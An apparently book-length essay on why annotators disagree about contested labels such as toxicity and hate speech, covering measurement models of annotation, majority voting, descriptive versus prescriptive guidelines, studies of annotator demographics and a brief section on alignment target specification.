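*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues for keeping every conception of fairness and similar ideals instead of choosing one. Each formal metric captures only one cluster of the things people mean by such a word, so an evaluation that drops some metrics to be consistent loses part of the concept. Keeping them all is good advice for reporting results, since a report can list several scores. But a lender who has to accept or refuse an application can't use all the scores unless somebody has decided what to do when they conflict.

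### Two annotators with nothing left to explain

Suppose Ines and Paul label comments for an online forum, and each has written rules that cover every awkward case and are precise enough for a programmer to turn into code. Ines calls a comment toxic if it would make a typical member of the group it concerns feel less welcome, whatever the writer intended. Paul calls a comment toxic if the writer means to demean somebody or knowingly risks doing so.

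A man on the forum writes to a woman with a Korean surname, "Your English is so good! Where did you learn it?" She was born in Ohio and learned English there. He meant the remark kindly and didn't know that anyone might mind, but she and many readers like her felt he was calling them foreigners. Ines and Paul agree on all of these facts, yet Ines labels the comment toxic and Paul does not.

Neither person has any tacit knowledge left to elicit. Each can predict the other's verdicts on the next thousand comments without error, but the team has two specifications instead of the one it wanted.

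The philosopher Charles Stevenson described this situation in the mid-twentieth century. He distinguished disagreement in belief, which the methods of science can normally settle, from disagreement in attitude. Resolving disagreements in belief often helps resolve disagreements in attitude, but according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, people who agree on all the facts may still have an unresolved ethical dispute. Stevenson also thought that moral judgments mainly express attitudes. The example does not depend on that view, since someone who believes in moral facts can say that either Ines or Paul is mistaken about them, and the team would still have to find out who.

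Ines and Paul may not share a concept of toxicity, but they disagree about more than a word. David Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. If Ines and Paul couldn't use the word "toxic", Ines would still hide the man's comment and Paul would still leave it up.

The example shows only that people can state their standards fully and still have different standards. We would need data to know how often this happens among real annotators, who get tired and can't state their rules perfectly.

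### What annotators believe and how reliably they say it

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement and build a statistical model of what can go wrong. They begin with the usual assumption that each item has one true label. Let *i* stand for the annotator, *j* for the item and *t* for the occasion, since the same person may label the same item twice. Then

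*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

where *Y* is the label the annotator gives and *μ*ⱼ is the true one. The other terms are sources of error. *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of the item, *ρ*ᵢ is whatever stays constant about the annotator, such as a lack of expertise, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is passing noise, such as tiredness. (Labels are categories and can't literally be added up. The sum sits on a hidden scale that fixes how probable each answer is.)

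For tasks such as judging offensiveness, Chew and colleagues drop the assumption of a single truth and give each annotator her own:

*μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ

Here *δ*ᵢⱼ is the stable difference between how annotator *i* reads the item and how people in general read it. The label she gives then depends on four things:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ ~ *f*(*μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, *β*ⱼ, *ρ*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢⱼₜ)

The sum *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ is the answer an annotator believes is correct, and the remaining terms affect how reliably she gives it. If one annotator always marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive, another never does, and each stands by the answer later, they differ in *δ*. Two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive may still differ in *ρ* because one of them keeps missing the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss," which training might correct.

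In this notation, a task whose difficulty is purely tacit has a *δ* close to zero, so careful work on the other terms brings the labels together. With a contested concept, *δ* stays large on some items however careful the work. Ines and Paul are the extreme case, because their labels contain no error and *δ* accounts for all of their disagreement.

Estimating *δ* requires unusual data. Chew and colleagues found it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, so each also judged their own earlier work.

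The two ideas of truth gave very different pictures. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When they counted only the answers that an annotator herself later rejected, ambiguity made errors less likely, with odds about a third lower. People who had gone against the consensus on an ambiguous pair tended to stand by what they had said. (The ninefold figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers worked out which items were ambiguous from the annotations themselves.)

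Chew and colleagues concluded that individual truths describe this dataset better than a shared one, but their own figures are more mixed. When they modelled who accepted whose answers, the item accounted for nearly as much variance (0.94) as the judge's strictness (1.16). How well particular pairs of annotators understood each other, which they call the hallmark of differing interpretation, accounted for only 0.23. Four annotators are also very few to draw conclusions from. They warn, too, that stable patterns of disagreement do not prove that there are several truths. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences, or one group may be specialists and the other beginners. A large *δ* is therefore a reason to ask people why they answered as they did.

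### What a larger panel measures

Most teams never estimate anything like *δ*. They collect a few answers per item and combine them into an *aggregated label*, usually by majority vote. This works very well if there is a correct answer. Suppose 25 annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, and the probability of that is

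Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.9996

The majority therefore gets about 4 items in 10,000 wrong, although each annotator gets 2,000 wrong. With only five annotators, the majority would still be right on 94% of items.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, if voters choosing between two options are competent and independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they think the near-infallibility of huge groups depends on premises that nobody has justified. They also think that independence and competence are in tension. This could happen in annotation, because the training that makes annotators competent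 also teaches them the same mistakes. A sufficiently blurred photograph will also fool all 25 annotators, so the 99.96% figure assumes ideal conditions.

Now suppose the pool contains two camps. On the comments where their standards diverge, 60% of the annotators say "toxic" and 40% say "not toxic", and none of them has made a mistake. A majority of a random panel of 25 will vote "toxic" about 85% of the time. In the other 15%, the smaller camp will have the majority by chance. If the team uses 1,000 annotators, the label will almost always be "toxic", and the team will know the size of the larger camp to within about 3 percentage points.

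That precisely measures the size of the camps, which is the wrong quantity. If the team recruits in another country, where the camps split 45% to 55%, a panel of 1,000 will return the opposite label almost as dependably. Annotators' mistakes also make the measurement of the camps slightly wrong. In the original population, if everybody applies their own standard correctly only 80% of the time, the share saying "toxic" settles at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% rather than 60%, however many annotators the team adds.

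A 60/40 split could come from two camps, or from a comment so hard to interpret that everyone applying one shared standard has a 60% chance of saying "toxic", and the split looks the same either way. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) makes the general point that very different sets of annotations can yield identical vote shares, and recommends recording who gave which answer. With that record, a team can check whether the same people side together from item to item. If it also asks them again a month later, it can check whether they give the same answers.

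When annotators disagree, machine learning researchers have tended to pick more reliable annotators, improve the method of aggregation or buy more labels. *Theory In, Theory Out* (2020) argues that no such technical measure can answer the question "what is hate speech?", and that a definition has to come from theory. The paper is right about the technical measures, but theorists of hate speech disagree too. A team that consults them will find several definitions and better understand how they differ.

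### Experts, errors and missing context

Sceptics can point out that competent judges also disagree on factual tasks, which would undermine the contrast between the second and third premises. CIFAR-10H is a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about fifty people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), the people were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, while eight image classifiers were unanimous on 83.5%.

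Unanimity among fifty people is a strict standard, though. If 51 people each mislabeled a random 2% of the images, they would all agree on about 36% of them. The actual mistakes were not random, since people confused deer with horses and cats with dogs. But each photographed animal was one or the other, and someone with the original photograph could tell which, even if the thumbnail doesn't show it. The retinal specialists who settled their differences by adjudication were in a similar position.

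The sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues studied are a more awkward case. Whether one sentence follows from another is hardly a moral question, yet the annotators stood by opposing answers. Some tasks with no moral content therefore also seem to lack an agreed standard. One annotator may judge what strictly follows, and another what a sensible reader would infer. Usually the team can choose one of these standards in the instructions without anyone feeling wronged, but someone would feel wronged by a choice between Ines and Paul.

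A more damaging reply to the third premise is that much of the disagreement about supposedly contested words comes from error or from context the annotators lacked. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these interact, as when an unclear task makes even a careful annotator inconsistent. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adds that when guidelines leave cases open, clearer instructions can often address the disagreement. All of this is true, and a team should try clarifying its instructions first.

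Clear instructions do not remove all disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' analysis of two datasets in which people judged which of two chatbot answers was better. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) also notes that annotators may disagree about an item even when the goal and guidelines are clear, because they reason about it from different perspectives.

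*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that tested its guidelines on about 50 pilot items, revised them to fix the gaps it found, and then had five people label each sample. All five gave different answers on only about 1% of the samples, which the paper takes as evidence that the remaining disagreements come from hard boundary cases rather than unclear instructions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

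So the third premise holds, but it applies to fewer cases than the raw rate of disagreement suggests. Removing errors still leaves disagreements caused by vague boundaries and ambiguous remarks. The argument needs only some cases in which people disagree for reasons, but a team can't tell from an agreement coefficient how many there are.

### Values in "pedestrian", and one specification per community

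Perhaps contested and ordinary concepts were never sharply distinct, because even "pedestrian" involves value choices, at least in borderline cases. Labels for everyday objects can also be disputed. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that when 44 annotators in five countries reviewed the original labels of photographs, many of them proposed a different label for some classes of object.

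It is best to concede this point. The distinction between the two sources applies to cases more than to words. People nearly always agree about who counts as a pedestrian, and a regulation can settle the few exceptions without convincing many people that the regulator has misunderstood what a pedestrian is. The disputed cases of "toxic" include some that each side regards as central.

The last objection is that a contested concept is only several tacit concepts with the same name. A critic who holds this view could accept nearly all of the argument so far and still deny that it matters. Each community has a shared sense of what is toxic, the critic would say, so a team need only elicit that sense from each community separately. Tools for doing this already exist. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that infers a separate true label for each subpopulation of annotators while still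 filtering out careless answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how they agree with one another, which also works when nobody has recorded their age or background.

This solution works when each community can have its own system, and in those cases there is no good reason to insist on a single standard. If every reader can set her own filter, Ines and Paul can each have the forum they want. But many decisions can't be divided up that way. The woman from Ohio and the man who wrote to her use the same forum, and his comment either stays up or is removed. Likewise, a bank must either grant a loan or refuse it, even if people disagree about what is fair.

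It is also hard to say who belongs to which community. People of the same age, religion and country disagree about toxicity, and the groups that *Beyond Majority Voting* finds are people who label alike, perhaps only because they share a bad habit of the kind Chew and colleagues warn about. Somebody has to decide which groups get their own standard. The members of a group also usually think the other groups are wrong, as the supporters of Gallie's bowling teams do, and don't see themselves as describing only what is "toxic for us".

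### Facts and norms in one answer

If a label depends on both facts and values, a team might try to collect them separately. Annotators would report only facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and the values would come from a policy that defines which facts count as violations. A program could then apply the policy to the annotators' reports, for example by labeling a comment a violation if it is obscene. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether somebody broke the rule.

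The researchers invented four codes of conduct, each with three features that count as a violation. An outfit broke the dress code if it showed a lot of skin, carried text or images, or included short shorts or a short skirt. A dog was unsuitable for an apartment building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive. The other codes covered school meals and comments on a forum. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. One group of participants saw only the features and said whether each was present, and the researchers inferred from the answers whether the item broke the rule. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the verdict. Twenty people in each group judged every item, and 3,373 people took part.

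The two procedures should logically give the same answer, but they didn't. Violations were more common when the researchers derived them from the features, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say the feature was present if they were judging a violation. The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among the meals that people already found hard to agree on.

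The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group the features along with the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This tested whether the second group had judged differently only because it knew more, since "high skin exposure" means one thing at an office and another at a party. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to about 10%. It also made no significant difference whether participants judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question asked about complying with the rule or breaking it.

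When the researchers trained image and text classifiers on the feature-based labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts, the classifiers found too many violations and were less accurate than ones trained on direct verdicts. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The classifiers are old, but this part of the result depends more on the labels than on the model. The sizes of the gaps can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, because the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present and recruited only online workers in the United States and Canada.

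Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the outfit or the dog the benefit of the doubt. Somebody who wrongly calls a dog large has described the world slightly wrong, while somebody who wrongly finds a violation may do harm to its owner. They did not test this explanation, but the arithmetic behind it is simple. Let *a* be the cost of a false accusation, *b* the cost of missing a real violation, and *p* the probability, in the annotator's mind, that the dog counts as large. Finding a violation has the lower expected cost only if

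*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for finding a violation is 50% confidence. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. A person who is 60% sure that a Labrador is "large" will then label the dog large but find that it doesn't violate a rule against large dogs.

This is how the tacit and the normative source combine in one label. People can't say how they judge a dog's size from a photograph, which is the tacit part. The same label also reflects how sure they think they should be before somebody gets a letter from the landlord, which is a question of value. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this threshold seemed to move with the question. They did not show that their participants disagreed about it, but people clearly can. Two annotators who see the same dog and are equally unsure about it may give different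 verdicts because one worries more about the owner and the other about the neighbours. A team that collects "just the facts" and adds the values afterwards has already let in an unknown value judgment about how much doubt to tolerate.

### The same division in AI alignment

Researchers who work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, face the problem on a larger scale, because their target is everything people might want rather than a single word. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty of specifying that target into three problems. The *normative* problem is to decide what the target should be. The *epistemic* problem is to find out what people want and what consequences an action will have. The *dynamic* problem is that the target changes over time.

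Großmann's normative problem is the same as the normative source. People's values differ and conflict, and he cites results from social choice theory to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. His epistemic problem is wider than the tacit source. It includes the problem that people's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they value, just as a tacit rule is hard to recover from examples. But it also covers ignorance about the world. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company to improve how two proteins bind, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on nearly the same interaction. The problem there was that nobody knew about the pathogen, not that people disagreed about values or couldn't put a rule into words.

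Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined, which goes further than the numbered argument. Under that argument, each conception may be well defined, and a developer who has openly chosen one can be held to it. He does accept that developers can specify the target of a narrow task, either explicitly or through examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and he illustrates the second method with toxic language. That seems to be the wrong illustration, because if Ines and Paul both label the examples, the labels will contain their dispute, and if only Ines labels them, somebody has chosen her standard, perhaps without noticing.

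Researchers often do seem not to notice that their target is contested, or at least not to say so. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment, published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive for research on language processing. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled what each paper was trying to align a system with, and their most common label was "underspecified". Some of those papers may well be clearer in the full text. But when Dönmez and Falenska read selected papers more closely, they also found that the papers often left out the values or norms that made a behaviour desirable, or confused them with the behaviour itself.

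The distinction between tacit and normative sources doesn't cover the dynamic problem, though the problem recalls Gallie's point that changing circumstances can alter what a contested concept covers. Großmann is most concerned about changes that the AI systems themselves cause. Suppose a forum adopts Ines's standard and its filter hides well-meant remarks about people's English for five years. New members may never have seen such a remark, so when one gets through, they may find it more shocking than anyone did before. If the team then surveys them to check its specification, the filter will have partly shaped their answers.

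## Toxicity and hate speech as labelling targets

Ines and Paul are fictional, and real annotators' standards are less clear-cut. Toxicity research offers many real examples, because researchers have asked many thousands of people to judge comments, sometimes with a definition and sometimes without. *Toxic* is the broader of the two usual terms. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses it for comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Hate speech* usually means an attack on people for who they are, for example for their religion or ethnicity. The first definition depends largely on how readers react, as Ines's standard does, while the second is a little closer to Paul's.

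### How a comment gets its label

A *toxicity classifier* gives a comment a score. The widely used Perspective API, built by Google's Jigsaw unit, returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an audience is to find the comment toxic. News sites, including the New York Times, have used it to moderate comments. These scores depend on a series of decisions about labels. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) faced nearly all of these decisions in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, for which they surveyed 17,280 people in the United States.

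Kumar and colleagues started with 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Most comments are harmless, so a random sample would have wasted the raters' time. They used scores from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, to pick 107,620 comments, giving extra weight to the scores at which raters in a pilot had disagreed most. This was sensible, but it meant that the definition of toxicity built into Perspective partly determined which comments people judged.

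In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues tested wording for their question by asking separate groups what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About 12% of the answers for "hateful" mentioned profanity, and none mentioned comments that were off-topic or unconstructive. For "toxic", 19% mentioned profanity and about 10% mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments. Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" because people read it most broadly. A team that picks the broad word has decided, perhaps without discussing it, that derailing a conversation belongs in the same category as threatening somebody.

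Each comment then went to five raters, all US residents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five seemed enough because, in a pilot with ten raters, after five ratings the average for 78% of comments was within 10% of its final value. But the averages reflect the views of this pool, so choosing the pool means deciding whose reactions count.

Kumar and colleagues considered two ways to combine the five ratings of each comment, taking the highest or taking the median. By the median, 53% of the comments were "not at all toxic". The highest ratings were spread fairly evenly over the whole scale, often because one rater out of five had objected. The researchers used the median so that a single outlier would not inflate the result. When four people see a pedestrian and a fifth doesn't, the fifth is probably mistaken, but a lone rater who finds a comment toxic may be the only one who belongs to the group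 it insults.

Last, somebody has to turn a score into a verdict. Kumar and colleagues counted a Perspective score above 0.75 as "toxic". As with the rule against large dogs, 0.75 suits somebody who thinks a false accusation three times as bad as a miss, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities. In this survey they weren't. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, the raters' median verdict was "toxic" for only about half. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" got 0.83, and every rater found it not at all toxic. (Jigsaw's classifier of 2021 is history by now, but teams that use newer ones still have to choose a threshold.)

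Rating a comment "toxic" does not settle what should be done with it. Of the comments rated at least slightly toxic, participants said they would not want to see 37%. When they wanted a comment hidden from themselves, they also wanted it removed from the internet about 70% of the time. About 30% of participants would never remove a comment, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one "extremely toxic".

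### What a short definition changes

One possible remedy for this disagreement is to give everyone the same definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, using German tweets about the refugee crisis. They first labelled 541 tweets themselves and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, although they knew the research definitions. They then recruited 56 people to judge 20 tweets. Of these, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition and gave their own opinion. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6.

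Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 over the two groups and three questions, and it did not consistently rise with the definition. Krippendorff himself recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. What the definition did change was how many tweets people wanted to ban:

| | With Twitter's rule | Without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
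| Wanted it banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |

Ross and colleagues asked people whether tweets were hate speech and whether they should be banned. Participants who weren't shown Twitter's rule on hateful conduct wanted to ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hate speech. Those who were shown it gave the same answer to both questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues inferred that these participants had partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. The rule's wording may explain why. It begins "You may not", so people who read it as a definition may have taken in the prohibition too.

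The study is small, with 56 people and 20 tweets. The difference in support for a ban is unlikely to be pure chance (*p* = 0.01), but the difference in the first row could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). The two groups also ranked the tweets in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.895 between the shares who called each one hate speech. Averages over 25 or 31 people can be quite stable even when the individuals disagree, as with the large panels of annotators.

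### Describing views and applying a policy

Ross and colleagues concluded that hate speech is a vague concept and that annotators need much more detailed guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested the second half of that. They distinguish *descriptive* labelling, in which annotators give their own view, from *prescriptive* labelling, in which annotators apply a policy that someone else has written. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

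| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's results match those of Ross and colleagues. A short definition has almost no effect on agreement, and its readers disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their own views. Detailed guidelines increased agreement greatly. Labelling more posts "not hateful" could raise agreement by chance alone, but the table implies that chance agreement was about 67% in the descriptive group and 71% in the prescriptive group, so nearly all of the gain is real agreement about particular posts.

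The prescriptive group's high kappa shows that people can learn a stipulated rule, but not that the rule is right. A *stipulation* is a decision to adopt one conception for a stated purpose, without claiming that it ends the dispute. The group's annotators reported what the guidelines imply, and one who thought the guidelines absurd could have applied them perfectly. If the guidelines had called a post hateful whenever it contained an even number of words, kappa would still have been close to 1. The high kappa therefore does not show that the low kappa came from poor instructions or that hate speech is uncontested.

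Röttger and colleagues think neither descriptive nor prescriptive labelling is better in itself, and that the choice should depend on what the data are for. A researcher who wants to study opinions needs descriptive labels, probably from dozens or hundreds of people for each post. A company that has to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, which *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends for moderation systems. Röttger and colleagues object to the usual practice of giving annotators a definition loose enough to leave room for their own views, because the resulting labels record neither a range of opinions nor a single policy.

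Prescriptive labelling also changes what a disagreement means. When annotators applying a policy disagree, either someone has misapplied it or it has a gap, and the team can fix both. Outsiders can also read the policy and object to it, which they can't do with a majority vote. Writing a detailed policy takes a lot of work, though. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and even guidelines that long leave some posts to the annotator's own judgement.

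Much of this benefit disappears if nobody records which rule led to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that annotators usually don't record this, and that only one earlier known method, used for a dataset on antisemitism, required them to. Safety auditors want the same traceability. When a user complains about a deleted comment, the team should be able to tell whether the annotators misapplied the policy or the user disagrees with the policy itself.

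### Training annotators in Myanmar

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team worked with eight native Burmese speakers to label Facebook posts before Myanmar's 2020 election. A United Nations mission had reported in 2018 on the part that hate speech on Facebook played in the violence against the Rohingya minority. The team combined the UN's definition of hate speech with a list of protected characteristics from Facebook, and legal experts in Yangon checked the result. The team asked for an exhaustive list of characteristics rather than a few examples, so that labels would depend less on each annotator. They also warned that whether a post is demeaning can depend on how its target takes it.

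The annotators worked in pairs. Each day, both members independently labelled the same 100 posts, then met with the trainer by video to discuss the posts they had labelled differently. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth batch.

The same team also reported how many posts each annotator labelled as hate speech. Across all annotators, the "yes" labels totalled 286 out of 800 in the first batch, then 48, 19 and 43 in the next three. The team had shuffled the posts, so the later batches are unlikely to have contained far less hate speech. The annotators had become much stricter about what they would call hate speech, and nearly all of this change came after the first session. It raised the agreement expected by chance from about 59% in the first batch to about 90% in the fourth. Correcting the two averages for chance gives roughly 0.24 and 0.31, a far smaller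 gain than the percentages suggest.

Nkemelu and colleagues had a reason for reporting percentage agreement, since chance-corrected figures are unstable when so few posts are hateful. If one annotator finds the single hateful post in a batch of 100 and her partner misses it, they agree on 99 posts but their kappa is 0. The chance-corrected figure of 0.31 is therefore only a rough guide. The annotators probably learned something, much of it about where to set the threshold for calling a post hateful.

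Where to set the bar is a question of value. The team told annotators that "The Burmese military is corrupt!" is not hate speech, because the military is not a protected group. Most people would accept that. Still, the annotators' agreement could not have shown it to be the right rule, any more than it could have shown that the original bar was too low. (Discussion did two jobs in Myanmar, teaching the rule and sharing background knowledge about politics. Whether it can also bring people's own values together is a separate matter.)

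### Who disagrees with whom

When annotators give their own views, some of the differences between them follow personal traits and experiences. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changes the odds that a person rates a random comment from their dataset as toxic, holding the others constant. Religion was the largest factor, multiplying the odds by 1.84 for people who called it very important in their lives. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied them by 1.64, having been a target of toxic content by 1.48, and being a parent by 1.33. People who had only witnessed such content were somewhat less likely to rate a comment as toxic (0.78), perhaps because they had grown used to it. Gender made no significant difference.

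If a comment has a 30% chance of being rated "toxic" by someone who isn't LGBTQ+, an odds ratio of 1.64 raises that to about 41% for someone who is. That difference would be enough to reverse some majority votes, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal.

In these data, conservatives and liberals flagged a random comment about equally often. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that politics mattered quite a lot when they separated posts by type and asked 641 Americans to rate 15 of them. More conservative participants rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44) but were more inclined to rate the African American English dialect as toxic. People with more conservative or traditionalist attitudes also objected more to swearing. The two results are compatible, because effects in opposite directions may well cancel out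 in a mixture of comments.

Ratings of the anti-Black posts were most strongly associated with scores on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Black and white participants differed only slightly, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Annotators' beliefs therefore predicted their labels much better than their race did. A second study, of 571 posts with six raters each, found weaker associations in the same direction.

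Results like these make it hard to treat all such disagreement as a dispute over values. Denying that racial inequality exists is a factual mistake, and there is a case for correcting a label that rests on it. An annotator who flags a harmless sentence in African American English may not have understood it. Sap and colleagues also measured how strongly people value the freedom to say offensive things, and those who valued it more rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (−0.47). That looks more like a difference of values, although one can believe in a right to say something and still call it racist. A correlation between annotators' demographics and their labels doesn't show whether they disagree because of errors or values.

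A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators, and the scores of a classifier trained on it match some annotators' judgments better than others'. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to the ratings of those who scored low.

Judgements of toxicity also differ by country. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study by Jiang and colleagues in which views of sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight countries regarded support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that raters from 50 countries scored the same comments differently for hatefulness. In the newer multilingual data of *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), kappa for toxicity ranges from 0.32 in German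 and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. These figures measure agreement among annotators within each language. They don't show that Turkish speakers in general agree more about toxicity, since each language had its own three annotators and its own comments. The three who labelled the Arabic comments came from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan.

Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement about toxicity. If the members of each group shared a sense of what is toxic, giving each group its own threshold for Perspective's toxicity scores should work almost as well as giving one to each person. Kumar and colleagues tried both, measuring how accurately each threshold predicted whether people wanted to see a comment. The best single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for age groups, the grouping that helped most, raised this to 44%, and a threshold for each person raised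 average accuracy to 68%. Some of that last gain is probably overfitting, because each personal threshold was fitted to only 20 ratings. The single threshold is also a very weak baseline. Even so, the gap between 44% and 68% suggests that people within a group often disagree.

### The people a correct classifier overrules

By the usual measures, toxicity detection looked nearly solved years ago. On Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, the best systems reached a ROC AUC of about 0.95, meaning that they had about a 95% chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. A comment counts as toxic in this measure if its aggregated label is "toxic". In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked how well a classifier does if each person's own view counts as correct for that person.

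Annotators' raw answers include slips, so their method first estimates how common slips are. The *primary label* is the one an annotator would give most often if she could judge the same comment many times without remembering. This is close to the individual truth in Chew and colleagues' model. Let *f* be the probability that on a given occasion she gives the other label instead. If she sees the comment twice, she contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a slip, so her rate of self-contradiction is

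*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), and therefore *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Jigsaw's data contain about 100,000 repeated judgments, so *r* can be measured directly. Among comments that 55 to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* about 0.176. The observed share of "toxic" labels, *s*, is a mixture of people who meant it and people who slipped. If *s*\* is the share whose primary label is "toxic", then

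*s* = *s*\*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*\*)*f*, and therefore *s*\* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

For a comment that six annotators in ten called toxic, correcting for slips gives *s*\* = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The remaining 35% would call the comment harmless most times they saw it. With a larger majority or more frequent slips, the correction could remove the minority altogether.

Gordon and colleagues then imagined an oracle, a perfect classifier that always returns the majority label. It scores 1.0 on every metric in the standard test. Against people's primary labels, its ROC AUC falls to 0.73 and its recall to 0.49, which means that when a person considered a comment toxic, the majority disagreed about half the time. The ROC AUC of a real classifier, built from a popular design for Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

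For tasks with a tacit target, the correction was small. After it, the oracle was still 99.7% accurate at choosing the right sense of a word and 91.1% accurate at naming the object in a small photograph. Its accuracy was lower for rating web pages for adult content (79.5%) and much lower for judging whether articles about climate were credible (62.6%). The oracle is perfect by construction, and it loses accuracy only because it gives a single verdict where people disagree, so better models can't recover these losses.

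Where annotators had judged the same comment three or more times, Gordon and colleagues could check their estimates, and the correction brought measured accuracy only about 27% closer to its true value. Without repeated judgments, they have to infer careless errors from patterns across annotators, and that estimate gives the toxicity oracle a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73. The 0.73 limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts. A model that output how divided people were could score higher on ROC AUC, although a platform would still have to hide the comment or leave it up. The deconvolution removes only careless errors, so people who have always misread sarcasm still count as holding an opinion.

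### Slips, readings and values

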